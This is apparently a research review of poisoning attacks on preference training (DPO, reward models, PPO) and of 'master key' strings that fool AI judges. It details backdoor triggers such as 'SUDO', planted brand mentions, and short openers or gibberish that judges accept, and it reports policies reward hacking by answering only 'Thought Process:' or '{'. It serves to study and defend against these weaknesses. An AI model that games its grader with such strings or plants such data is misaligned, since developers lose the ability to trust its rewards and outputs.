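A judge that overrates the sentence "This answer has been checked step by step" will presumably do so whatever the prompt is, so no trigger is involved. Pathmanathan and colleagues found attacks without a trigger much harder. Even when they selected which pairs to alter, they had to swap the labels on about 25% of the data, which had the same effect as swapping 50% at random.

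That 25% figure is probably too high for an odd planted sentence. When an attacker swaps labels without a trigger, the clean pairs contradict the poisoned ones by training the policy to prefer harmless responses to similar prompts. If the attacker plants a sentence that nobody else writes, no clean pairs contradict the preference for it. The figure is a better guide for a widespread style, such as a confident tone, which also appears in clean pairs and is sometimes in the rejected response.

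None of these attacks planted an exact string without a trigger. The nearest evidence comes from Ferrara and colleagues' signature experiment, in which they used no trigger but asked the policy for a signature.

### How far the planted text lies from what the policy already writes

The topic of a prompt can also serve as a trigger. Wu and colleagues planted a negative stance toward AI in 10% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, using only prompts about AI. Of their two models, Pythia-2.8B then expressed the stance in 30% of its answers and Qwen2.5-7B in 7%. Fu and colleagues got much higher figures from several models with less than a third of that poisoning rate.

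Before DPO, these two models were unlikely to write the stance. Pythia gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs, and Qwen did so in 1.3%. Training reversed the ranking in nearly all the pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the stance may have stayed uncommon because DPO trains only the relative preference between the two responses. They ran each configuration once, so part of the difference between 30% and 7% could be chance.

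A developer might not have noticed anything wrong, because scores on an ordinary helpfulness test rose after the poisoned training, from 39.4 to 40.4 for Pythia and from 58.2 to 76.5 for Qwen.

In the opposite case, an attack makes the policy give a familiar answer when it is wrong. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, attacked models that answer questions about images. They wanted the models to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden, call red cars blue and red traffic lights green. They planted no text, and every label in their data was correct. In a typical poisoned pair, the image showed Biden, the chosen response named Biden and the rejected one named Trump.

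Jian and Yang changed the images' pixels too slightly for a person to notice easily. They adjusted the pixels until training on the altered pair would move the model's parameters in the same direction as an update that would make the model say "Biden" for pictures of Trump. They then mixed the altered pairs into about 12,300 clean ones and trained the model for two epochs.

With 2% of the pairs poisoned (roughly 250), Qwen3-VL-2B identified Trump as Biden in 79.8% of new, unaltered pictures and called red lights green in 98% of them. With 5% poisoned, it called red cars blue in 66.5% of pictures. Random pixel changes of the same size succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. Careful selection of pairs, which made a large difference in Pathmanathan and colleagues' results, added only 6 to 7 points here.

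Training produced these answers easily because the model could already write them. The responses in the poisoned pairs were its own descriptions of other pictures, and a question such as "What color is the car?" has few plausible answers. In a separate run on the car task, Jian and Yang found that the policy's average preference for the correct answer over the false one, measured on pictures of red cars, had only shrunk to around zero after two epochs. The policies that Wu and colleagues trained had reversed their preference almost completely, yet they wrote the planted stance far less often than Qwen3-VL-2B called red cars blue.

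Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers generated the answers. Jian and Yang used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Once "blue" is slightly more probable than "red", the model outputs "blue" every time. Fu and colleagues drew tokens at random from the most probable ones that together make up 90% of the probability. A policy can then produce a planted name that isn't the most probable, but a name with a very small probability may never appear. A count of planted text therefore depends on the decoding method as well as the training.

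Training for more epochs did not remove the attack. Jian and Yang trained for five epochs at a poisoning rate of 8%. Attack success was high by the second epoch and stayed high for the identity and traffic-light tasks. For cars, it peaked in the second epoch and then declined moderately. This test does not show whether later training on clean data would undo the damage, because the poisoned pairs stayed in the data.

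Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of a response, and it teaches a policy to produce text foreign to it far more reliably than DPO does. When Fu and colleagues poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data instead of the DPO data, the average increase was 86.4 points rather than 3.6 in Phi-2, and 95.3 rather than 42.5 in Llama-3-8B. Wu and colleagues also had much more success with supervised fine-tuning. With 2% of the examples poisoned, two models refused harmless requests about topics such as preventing self-harm 92% and nearly 100% of the time. However, a flat refusal is easier to learn than the opinion about AI they tried to plant with DPO, so comparing these results does not isolate the effect of the training method.

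Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the chosen responses before starting DPO. Developers who do this would expose the policy to the planted text twice. Fu and colleagues kept their fine-tuning data clean in their main experiments, so their DPO results may understate how often a policy trained this way would reproduce the planted text.

### Styles that nobody planted

Describing the manipulation as a poisoning rate assumes that most of the data is clean. But a judge's own preferences can affect every pair, in which case a small dataset is enough to make the policy reproduce the planted text.

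In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, a model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote eight short Chinese essays for each of 32 prompts. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared each pair of essays twice, reversing their order the second time, and only pairs with matching verdicts entered the training data. The first DPO run used 89 pairs and took less than five minutes. After training, a measure of repeated passages fell from 0.114 to zero, a score for colloquial style rose from 2.06 to 3.67, and the median essay shrank from 237 to 151 characters.

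The judge also preferred the new essays to the old ones, giving the new essays a win rate of 83% with ties counted as half. This figure comes from 24 comparisons on eight prompts, and the same judge had supplied the training labels, so it partly measures how well the policy had learned that judge's preferences. The drop in repetition is stronger evidence because a program counted the repetitions.

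Adding data hardly changed how the policy fared in the judge's comparisons. A later policy, trained on 240 pairs with a weak supervised term, won 48% of its comparisons with the policy trained on 89 pairs. The additional training did change the wording, since a stock construction equivalent to "not only … but even more" disappeared from the later policy's essays.

The task was easier than planting a phrase for three reasons. The policy had written both essays in each pair, so the data contained only the kind of text it already produced. All the labels came from the same judge, so the data lacked the clean majority that counteracts an ordinary poisoning attack. Finally, the clearest change was a reduction in repetition, and DPO often widens its margins mainly by making rejected responses less likely, which suits removing repetition better than adding a sentence.

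Some preference data has no judge at all. The delta-learning approach, which supplied part of the data for Olmo 3, takes one response from a larger model and one from a smaller model and always labels the larger model's response as chosen. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied what else such labels teach. Suppose the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a share p₁ of its responses and the smaller model in a share p₂. Someone who sees only that feature, and guesses at random when it appears in both responses or neither, can identify the chosen response with an accuracy of

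1/2 + |p₁ − p₂|/2.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 60% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%, the accuracy is 70%. When only one of the two responses has bullet points, that response is the chosen one 86% of the time. More data from the same two models does not weaken this pattern. The difference in bullet-point use can also be larger within one subject, such as mathematics, than in the dataset as a whole.

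Curci and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could tell two models' responses to school math problems apart using only formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, and not length. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation, it scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. Policies trained on data from a single pair of models learned to rank their training pairs more accurately than policies trained on responses from many models with a judge's labels, a difference of about 27%, but they did worse on benchmarks. For OLMo2-1B, the average benchmark score fell by 0.14 points with the single-pair data and rose by 4.80 with the many-model data.

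Curci and colleagues conclude that the policies were exploiting superficial differences between the two models. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not report how often the trained policies used the formatting. The policies may have learned to recognize the larger model's style without writing in it much more often. A direct test would require removing the stylistic differences from the training data, which the researchers considered impractical for such a varied dataset. They instead drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, and average results improved for three of the four policies they tested.

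With this kind of labeling, an outsider who could get the larger model to use a particular phrase would not need to fool a judge, because the larger model's responses are automatically labeled as chosen.

### From a fooled judge to the policy's own answers

None of these experiments tests whether text planted to win over a judge appears in the answers of a policy trained on that judge's labels. Fu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues trained policies and measured the planted content in the policies' answers, but they marked the responses with that content as chosen themselves. The study of Chinese essays used a real judge, trained a policy and measured its outputs, but included no planted text.

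An outsider would need to plant more text with a real judge, which wouldn't always choose the response containing it. In the data from Fu and colleagues, the response with the name was the chosen one in every poisoned pair. A judge with a mild bias would sometimes reject that response, and early in training each loss roughly cancels a win. To match the net effect of poisoning 3% of the pairs, wins would have to exceed losses by 3% of all pairs. If the judge picks the response with the planted text in 90% of the comparisons where only one response has it, those comparisons must make up 3.75% of the data. With random pairing, the outsider would have to plant the text in about 1.9% of the responses. If the judge picks it only 60% of the time, that rises to about 8%.

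An outsider could exploit the other differences between the responses, which these figures ignore. GPT-4o-mini had inserted the names into responses that were already the better ones in their pairs. ArmoRM, a reward model that Fu and colleagues used for evaluation, gave the responses with Tesla an average score of 59.5, compared with 60.6 for the original chosen responses and 55.3 for the rejected ones. A judge with similar standards would often have picked the response with Tesla even though the addition slightly lowered its score. An outsider who adds a phrase mainly to good answers can therefore get it into the chosen responses even if the judge doesn't overrate the phrase.

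## Does a reward model between labels and policy pass the bias on?

A reward model usually passes the bias on if the policy already writes the favored text occasionally. In experiments with bold type and lists, a few hundred manipulated pairs were enough to bias a reward model, and policies trained on its scores used both formats more often. When the policy rarely wrote what the manipulated labels favored, the bias often reached the reward model but not the policy.

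### Two opposite expectations

In theory, training with a reward model leads to the same optimal policy as DPO. A bonus b for a phrase again multiplies that policy's odds of writing it by exp(b/β). Any difference must come from how the reward model learns the bonus and how close reinforcement learning gets to the optimal policy.

This equivalence assumes a policy flexible enough to express whatever the reward model learns. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy counterexample with three possible answers and a policy that has only one adjustable parameter. In this example, the mix of pairs compared affects even the optimum. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the first answer a probability of 21% and the second 48%. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and third answers, it gave the first 47% and the second 21%.

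A reward model might filter out the bias. It learns a single scoring rule from the whole dataset, so manipulating one pair in 200 could easily have little effect on that rule, and the policy never trains on the planted text itself.

A reward model may learn from a few pairs to favor bold type, then apply that preference to every response the policy writes during training. A manipulation that affected 500 pairs can then influence hundreds of thousands of scores. If the manipulation is a rare phrase, the clean data contains few counterexamples, so little may offset the bias.

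### A few hundred pairs can bias a reward model

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced the effect of bold type and lists from the preference data to the reward model and on to the policy. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted the examples that contained either format. Then they added pairs in which a formatted response was labeled chosen and the same response with the format removed was labeled rejected.

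They trained Llama-3-8B reward models on these mixtures and tested them on 200 similar pairs per format. The table shows how often the formatted version got the higher score. Except in the first row, each figure comes from a reward model whose added pairs all concerned the format being tested.

| Pairs added | Share of the data | Bold preferred | Lists preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
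| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

So the filter failed even when biased pairs made up well under 1% of the data. About 500 pairs gave the reward model roughly the same bias as GPT-4 Turbo, a popular AI judge at the time. On the same kind of test, GPT-4 Turbo preferred bold type 89.5% of the time and lists 75.75% of the time.

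The added pairs were unusually easy to learn from because, unlike most pairs in a real pool, their two responses differed only in format.

These percentages also don't measure the size of the bonus. A reward model that gives bold text an extra 0.01 points every time scores it higher in 100% of pairs, yet at β = 0.1 that bonus multiplies the policy's odds of using bold by only 1.1. A bonus of 0.5 points would also produce 100%, but it would multiply the odds by about 150. Predicting what a policy will do therefore requires the difference in scores.

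### Why online training amplifies the bias more

To see what policies made of the bias, Zhang and colleagues took a reward model fitted to data with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. The starting policy, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, rarely used bold type. They trained it in three ways:

- For offline DPO, the policy wrote five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts before training began. The reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a preference pair.
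- Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000. In each round the updated policy wrote new responses, and it also became the new reference policy.
- PPO scored the policy's new responses throughout training.

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

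All three methods amplified both formats relative to the starting policy. Iterative DPO reached offline DPO's level of bias after its first round, with 20,000 pairs instead of 60,000, and then went well beyond it. PPO also exceeded offline DPO, by a wide margin for bold type but by only two percentage points for lists. Since the same reward model supplied the labels for all three, the comparison is between offline and online training. It does not show whether DPO on the original labels would have done better or worse.

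The gap for bold type makes sense given how rarely the policy uses bold at first. A prompt can yield a preference pair that teaches bold only if at least one of its five responses contains it. When the policy uses bold in 0.37% of its responses, fewer than 2% of prompts meet that condition, and offline training is limited to those. Once the rate has risen to 4.2%, about 19% of prompts do. Online training can use these new responses, so each increase makes the next one easier. Lists already appeared in 27% of responses, which left less to gain.

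Replacing the reference policy each round adds to the effect, because the penalty then keeps the policy near the previous round's result instead of the original model. If the bonus multiplies the odds by 10 in each round, three rounds trained to their optimum would multiply them by 1,000. PPO kept its original reference, but its penalty started at a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, so some of PPO's lead over offline DPO may come from the looser penalty.

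Zhang and colleagues add that a policy can change the format more easily than it can improve the content. A developer might not notice the difference, because the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, rose from 10.2% to 33.1% under iterative DPO.

Other factors besides the planted pairs probably contributed. Two public models started from the same fine-tuned Llama and used reward models trained on larger collections of ordinary preference data. The one trained by iterative DPO used bold in 41.5% of its answers, and the one trained by PPO used it in 7.9%. In an offline experiment, even the reward model fitted to the data without bold or lists made a policy use both more often, though the manipulated reward models had a stronger effect.

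Newer reward models still make errors that optimization can find. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark scored optimized nonsense higher than GPT-5's answers.

### A reward model can prefer a word that the judge dislikes

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested what a reward model learns when a word appears mainly in good answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a weaker one that didn't, with roughly equal probability. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the top and bottom responses formed a pair.

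In 41.2% of the pairs, only the chosen response contained the word "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its labels scored the one with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such comparisons. The reward model had learned a preference opposite to GPT-4.1's from the correlation between "AI" and the chosen responses.

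The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100% both under PPO with this reward model and under DPO on the same pairs, so the reward model did not protect the policy from the bias here.

Even an unbiased quality score would have pushed this policy toward the word "AI", because the policy's good answers tended to contain it. The researchers confirmed this with four independent reward models, all of which preferred text without the word when the content was similar. For each model, they drew several answers from the policy and kept the one with the highest score. The word still became more common as they drew more answers.

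To isolate the reward model's bias, the researchers used the same preference pairs to train reward models for two policies in which the word had no connection to quality. PPO raised the word's frequency from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B, measured at the point in training where the answers were best. The bias passed through, but the increase was small compared with the rise to nearly 100%. An outsider who plants a phrase in a pool of other models' responses is closer to this case, unless the developer also fine-tunes the policy on that pool.

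Hahm and colleagues also mixed their biased pairs into ordinary human-labeled data and trained reward models on the mixture. When 5% of the pairs were biased, using the reward model to pick the best of several answers made the word more common, by about as much as with the fully biased dataset. That share is several times what Zhang and colleagues needed, perhaps because the two responses in each of Hahm's biased pairs differed in quality as well as in the word.

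### When the bias stops at the reward model

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to make a policy obey harmful requests whenever the prompt ended with the trigger "SUDO". They added the trigger to some prompts in a harmlessness dataset and swapped the labels so that the more harmful response counted as chosen. The trigger is in the prompt, not the response, but the experiment still shows how far the effect of manipulated labels carries through reward model and policy training.

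A small amount of poisoned data was enough to make the reward model usually prefer the less safe response when the trigger was present. Without poisoning, it scored the safer response higher in 73% of test pairs with the trigger. That share fell to 42.5% when 0.5% of the training pairs (212) were poisoned, and to 28% when 5% were. The model's accuracy on prompts without the trigger did not fall.

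Backdooring the policy took a much higher poisoning rate. After one epoch of PPO, Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters still answered harmlessly at a rate of 4%, and the backdoor appeared only at 5%. A rate of 3% was enough if PPO ran for two epochs or if all the poisoned prompts were about murder, though the murder-only attack generalized poorly to other topics.

Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker can't control what the policy writes during reinforcement learning, so the corrupted reward model may have no harmful answers to reward. They also suspect that training on human preferences tolerates some wrong labels because annotators often disagree.

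The 5% threshold also depends on how often the trigger appeared in training. PPO reused the prompts from the preference data, so one training prompt in 200 contained "SUDO" at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and one in 20 did at 5%. A planted phrase needs no trigger, so the threshold is probably below 5% for a phrase that the policy already writes occasionally.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, repeated this kind of attack on newer models and poisoned each stage separately. Their trigger was a sentence asking for an honest answer, and they counted how often the final policy complied with harmful requests that contained it.

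Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples used for supervised fine-tuning, or about 90 examples, made the models comply more than 90% of the time. PPO with a clean reward model then reduced this to nearly zero. Poisoning only the reward model had almost no effect, even with 5% of its pairs manipulated. Poisoning both the fine-tuning examples and the reward model worked on the larger models, but not on the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B.

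This supports the explanation that the policy has to produce the behavior before the reward model can reinforce it. Fine-tuning supplied the harmful answers, and the corrupted reward model kept PPO from removing them. Rando and Tramèr also used poisoned data for fine-tuning in their main runs, which may be why they succeeded at 5%. But they state that their attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, so the two papers disagree on this point.

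DPO did not need that help, because the chosen responses it trains on already contain the behavior. With clean fine-tuning, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs made the policy comply with 92.8% of the requests, and poisoning 2% made it comply with all of them. This agrees with Pathmanathan and colleagues, who corrupted DPO with even fewer pairs by selecting them carefully.

A clean training stage between two poisoned ones can also keep a backdoor from carrying over. When Sanderson and colleagues ran clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and PPO with a poisoned reward model, little of the backdoor remained for PPO to revive. But a backdoor planted during the DPO stage persisted through PPO.

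### Brand names without a trigger

In the experiment closest to planting a phrase, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tried to get a policy to mention one of six targets, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a positive or negative light, without using a trigger. Google's PaLM 2 rewrote good replies to mention the target this way while staying close to the originals.

They labeled the rewritten replies as better than ordinary rejected ones. Further pairs taught the reward model that mentioning the target with the wrong sentiment was worse than mentioning it with the right sentiment or not mentioning it. These pairs made up 1% of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and about 5% of the other dataset, a part of HH-RLHF. They also added the rewritten replies to the fine-tuning data.

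On HH-RLHF, the reward models preferred the planted reply to the original good one in 95% of pairs when the target sentiment was positive and in 80% when it was negative. Without poisoning, the figures were 31% and 14%. The models had never seen this comparison in training, so they had generalized from easier ones.

For reinforcement learning, the team used *best-of-N training*. The policy writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks one, and the policy trains on the picked answers by ordinary fine-tuning. The team counted a combination of dataset, target and sentiment as a success if the desired mention became more frequent and appeared for at least 10% of prompts. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 combinations succeeded. With positive sentiment, 10 of the 12 combinations had the desired mention for at least 95% of prompts. Negative mentions were harder to instill, and in five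 cases the rate stayed at 3% or below.

These rates describe the answer that the poisoned reward model ranked first, so they overstate how often a user would see the bias in a single answer. If a policy mentions Pfizer in 10% of its answers, a set of 32 answers has a 97% chance of containing at least one that mentions it, and a strongly biased reward model will usually pick such an answer.

The same arithmetic shows how much the starting frequency matters. If the policy mentions a target in 0.1% of its answers, only about 3% of prompts have an answer that mentions it for the reward model to choose. The share rises to 28% of prompts when the starting frequency is 1%, and to about 82% when it is 5.3%.

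In these experiments, every attack succeeded if the fine-tuned policy already made the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a policy above that rate. But they did not run this attack, and their results don't show that a rate above 5.3% is necessary. A lower rate might be enough with more rounds of training.

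They also simulated the opposite case, in which a clean reward model ranks the poisoned policy's answers. The reward model seldom picked an answer with a planted mention until most of the answers contained one. They therefore recommend taking the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data from different sources.

### Why one theory finds DPO harder to poison

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many preference pairs an attacker must add to bring the trained policy close to a chosen target policy. They found that as the target moves away from the reference policy, DPO becomes harder to poison relative to training through a reward model, which looks like the reverse of what these experiments found.

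Their analysis uses simplified models in which the reward and the score that determines a response's probability are both weighted sums of the response's features. Training also includes a quadratic penalty with weight λ, which keeps the policy's parameters near those of the reference policy in DPO and keeps the reward model's parameters near zero.

Suppose first that the attacker supplies all the data. At the optimum, the pull of the pairs has to balance the penalty. A pair with margin m contributes m × σ(−m), which is never more than about 0.28, because a pair loses influence as its margin grows. To move the policy a distance D from the reference, ignoring the small error that the attacker tolerates, DPO therefore requires at least

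λD² / 0.28

pairs. For a reward model whose parameters need to reach size R, about λR² / 0.28 pairs are enough.

R can be much smaller than D. The best policy shifts by the reward divided by β, so R = βD if the reward model and the policy use the same features. At β = 0.1 and with equal λ, the attacker would need about a hundredth as many pairs for the reward model, because a small change to the reward takes few pairs to teach and the second stage magnifies it.

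With n clean pairs already in the data, the bounds become

DPO: at least λD² / 0.28 − n

Reward model: at most (λR² + 2nR) / 0.28.

With a lot of clean data, the second bound is dominated by the term 2nR, which grows in proportion to the distance to the target. The first bound grows with the square of that distance, so the ratio of the first bound to the second rises as the target gets farther away. A policy meant to write something very unlike its usual text is a distant target in this sense.

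However, the DPO bound is often uninformative. With 100,000 clean pairs, it is negative unless λD² exceeds about 28,000. It also depends entirely on a parameter penalty that is not in the standard DPO loss.

In both the theory and the experiments, reward models are easy to corrupt, but the results differ for the second stage, when the policy is trained on the reward model. Nika and colleagues assume that the learner finds the exact best policy for the learned reward, whereas PPO has to find the rewarded text by sampling. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, the attack failed at this search. The theory is a better guide when the policy already writes the favored text often enough for PPO to find it easily, as it did with lists.

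### Taking the bias out of the reward model

A developer who knows which format the labels are biased toward could delete the affected pairs. Zhang and colleagues tried this on UltraFeedback and lost 57% of the data, because lists are common. The resulting reward model was nearly neutral between formatted and plain text, but worse at judging everything else.

Their alternative, adapted from earlier work on length, is a reward model with two outputs, or *heads*. One head is supposed to score quality (q) and the other format (f). During training, the sum q + f has to predict the labels. A further term in the loss controls what each head responds to:

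|correlation of q with the format count| − correlation of f with the format count

The format count is, for instance, the number of bold words in a response. Minimizing this term pushes the correlation for q toward zero and the one for f toward 1. The format head thus absorbs the part of the preference that formatting explains, and the developer keeps only the quality head for scoring. (The paper's text names the format head at this point, but that contradicts its own loss.)

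The correlation became unstable for rare formats. Fewer than 2% of responses contained bold type, so many training batches had none. The researchers therefore grouped pairs with the format together and skipped the extra term for batches without it. The table compares the results, and its last four columns give accuracy on parts of RewardBench, a public test for reward models, excluding pairs that differed in these formats.

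| Reward model | Bold preferred | Lists preferred | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Affected pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The two-head model removed almost as much bias as deletion did, with little or no loss of accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues used it only to re-rank existing models and did not train a policy on its scores. A nearly neutral reward model can still pass bias on to a policy, as the one they fitted to filtered data did when it led a policy to use more bold and more lists. Like BA-DPO, the method also works only for features that the developer knows to look for.

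Methods that do not require naming the feature have had mixed results. Hahm and colleagues ran PPO with three reward models designed to resist misleading patterns. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the word "AI" still spread to all answers. It reached at most 59% of answers with InfoRM, which is meant to discard irrelevant information, and at most 67% with RRM, which trains on additional recombined pairs. However, the InfoRM and RRM policies also improved less. They won 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting policy, respectively, while WARM's won more than 90%.

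Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers limited the spread of the word "AI" more effectively, but slowly. For three rounds, the word spread as fast as before. By then nearly all the new answers contained it, so most new pairs had it in both answers and did not train the reward model to favor it. In the fifth round, PPO, which restarted from the original policy each time, no longer increased the word's frequency much. Answer quality also rose more slowly than in earlier rounds.

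## What did the "master key" reports show about policies?

The reports on master keys show that a policy can end up answering nearly every question with the same two words because its judge keeps accepting them. But they also describe a judge with a known weakness that the policy never learned to exploit. Most of their measurements involve only judges.

### A training run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues discovered master keys through the collapsed run described earlier. In that run, they used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy wrote four responses to each question.

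During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved sharply away from the starting model despite a small penalty for doing so. After training, the policy answered 94.26% of 5,000 new questions with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." Nearly all the other responses were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses correct.

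The policy probably found the trick by stopping early. Worked solutions often begin with such words, and a response that ended there earned the same reward as a complete, correct solution. If the policy's real attempts passed less than 90% of the time, stopping early raised its average reward.

Zhao and colleagues did not report how often the starting policy stopped after an opener, so it is unclear exactly how much training amplified this behavior. They also describe only one run that collapsed and one that did not, which is little evidence of how common such failures are.

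### How often judges accept the strings

Most of the paper tests judges on fixed responses. Zhao and colleagues chose ten strings: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six openers, including "Solution" in four languages. They submitted each string as the complete answer to every question in five test sets. The first three columns of figures show how often each judge accepted a string on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The last column gives the average acceptance rate for all ten strings on questions from many subjects.

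| Judge | "Thought process:" | "Solution" | ":" | All ten, many subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 88.7% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.8% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 51.4% |
| General-Verifier | 55.2% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 38.6% | 27.0% | 43.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 31.0% | 29.6% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.8% | 32.2% | 53.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 35.9% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
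| OpenAI o1 | 10.8% | 9.9% | 6.4% | 0.9% |

How often a judge accepted the strings depended on the questions and on which string was used. Claude 4 Sonnet almost never accepted them on questions from many subjects, but it accepted them 28.2% of the time on average on AIME, a harder set of competition problems. o1's average on AIME was 0.4%, one of its lowest rates, and its highest was 17.6%, on grade-school arithmetic. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" on more than half of the MATH problems and "Solution" on hardly any.

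The general-purpose judges made these mistakes despite instructions to answer no when a solution was unclear or incomplete. Asking a judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. On grade-school arithmetic, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of these mistakes from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted the strings more often than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, which combined low false-positive rates with good accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions.

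If that explanation is right, such a judge's verdict hardly depends on the response, so many different empty responses would earn the reward. Which one a policy learns to produce would then depend largely on what it tends to write.

### Training a judge to reject openers

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues trained judges called Master-RMs. They started with an existing set of 160,000 responses that Qwen2.5-72B had labeled correct or incorrect. For 20,000 of the questions, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new step-by-step solution, and the researchers kept only its first sentence, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labeled all these sentences incorrect and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples.

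The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average, and 2.9% of the time for the worst combination of string and test set. None of the strings appeared in the added examples, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. It agreed with human graders about as closely as GPT-4o did.

The added fragments account for only a small part of the improvement. An earlier judge, fine-tuned from the same model on the original 160,000 examples, already accepted the strings only 1.1% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for the model before fine-tuning. The fragments mattered more in the worst case, where the earlier judge still accepted a string 11.5% of the time.

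Zhao and colleagues evaluated the Master-RMs only on fixed responses. Their results do not show whether a policy trained against one would keep answering questions or find another weakness.

### Two similar judges, one exploited

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had described a similar collapse two months earlier in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems with GRPO. A program first compared each answer with the reference, and a judge with 1.5 billion parameters reviewed only the answers the program rejected. In one run the judge was an ordinary reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In another it was the same model after the researchers had fine-tuned it to check answers more accurately.

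With the fine-tuned judge, the reward jumped after about 450 iterations, but GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy did not rise and later fell steeply. The policy had begun to write a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. With the original judge, the reward continued to match GPT-4o's assessment, and the policy averaged higher on math tests, 57.3 compared with 55.6.

Tests on fixed responses would not have predicted this difference. In those tests, the original judge accepted meaningless symbols as answers 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time. The fine-tuned judge accepted symbols more often (29.5%) and gibberish less often (10.6%), yet a policy learned to write gibberish for the fine-tuned judge.

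Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the original judge. But both runs started from the same model, so strength alone cannot be the reason. There may also be differences between individual strings that the averages don't show, since Lyu and colleagues later found that the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%.

A judge with few weaknesses did protect the policy. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B-Ia as the judge, which gives its verdict without reasoning first and accepted each of six kinds of fake answer at most 1.1% of the time. The rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

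### From whole answers to appended phrases

Zhao and colleagues had picked their strings by hand, but Li, Wu and Liu (2025) automated the search in *AdvJudge-Zero*. They gave a model a question and a cue for the solution, then followed its most probable continuations for up to seven tokens. This produced several hundred candidates per question, and they kept those that changed a judge's verdict from no to yes. Because a language model was likely to write these strings, a policy might also write them during training.

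They first submitted each string as the whole answer, as Zhao and colleagues had done. They tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that fooled the judge.

This measure counts a question if any of the strings works, so a policy that settles on one string would do much worse. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, at least one of the 936 strings worked on 99.85% of the questions, but the highest-ranked string worked on 32.7%. Some single strings were far more effective. The word "Okay" followed by a comma made Qwen3-30B accept 85% of MATH problems.

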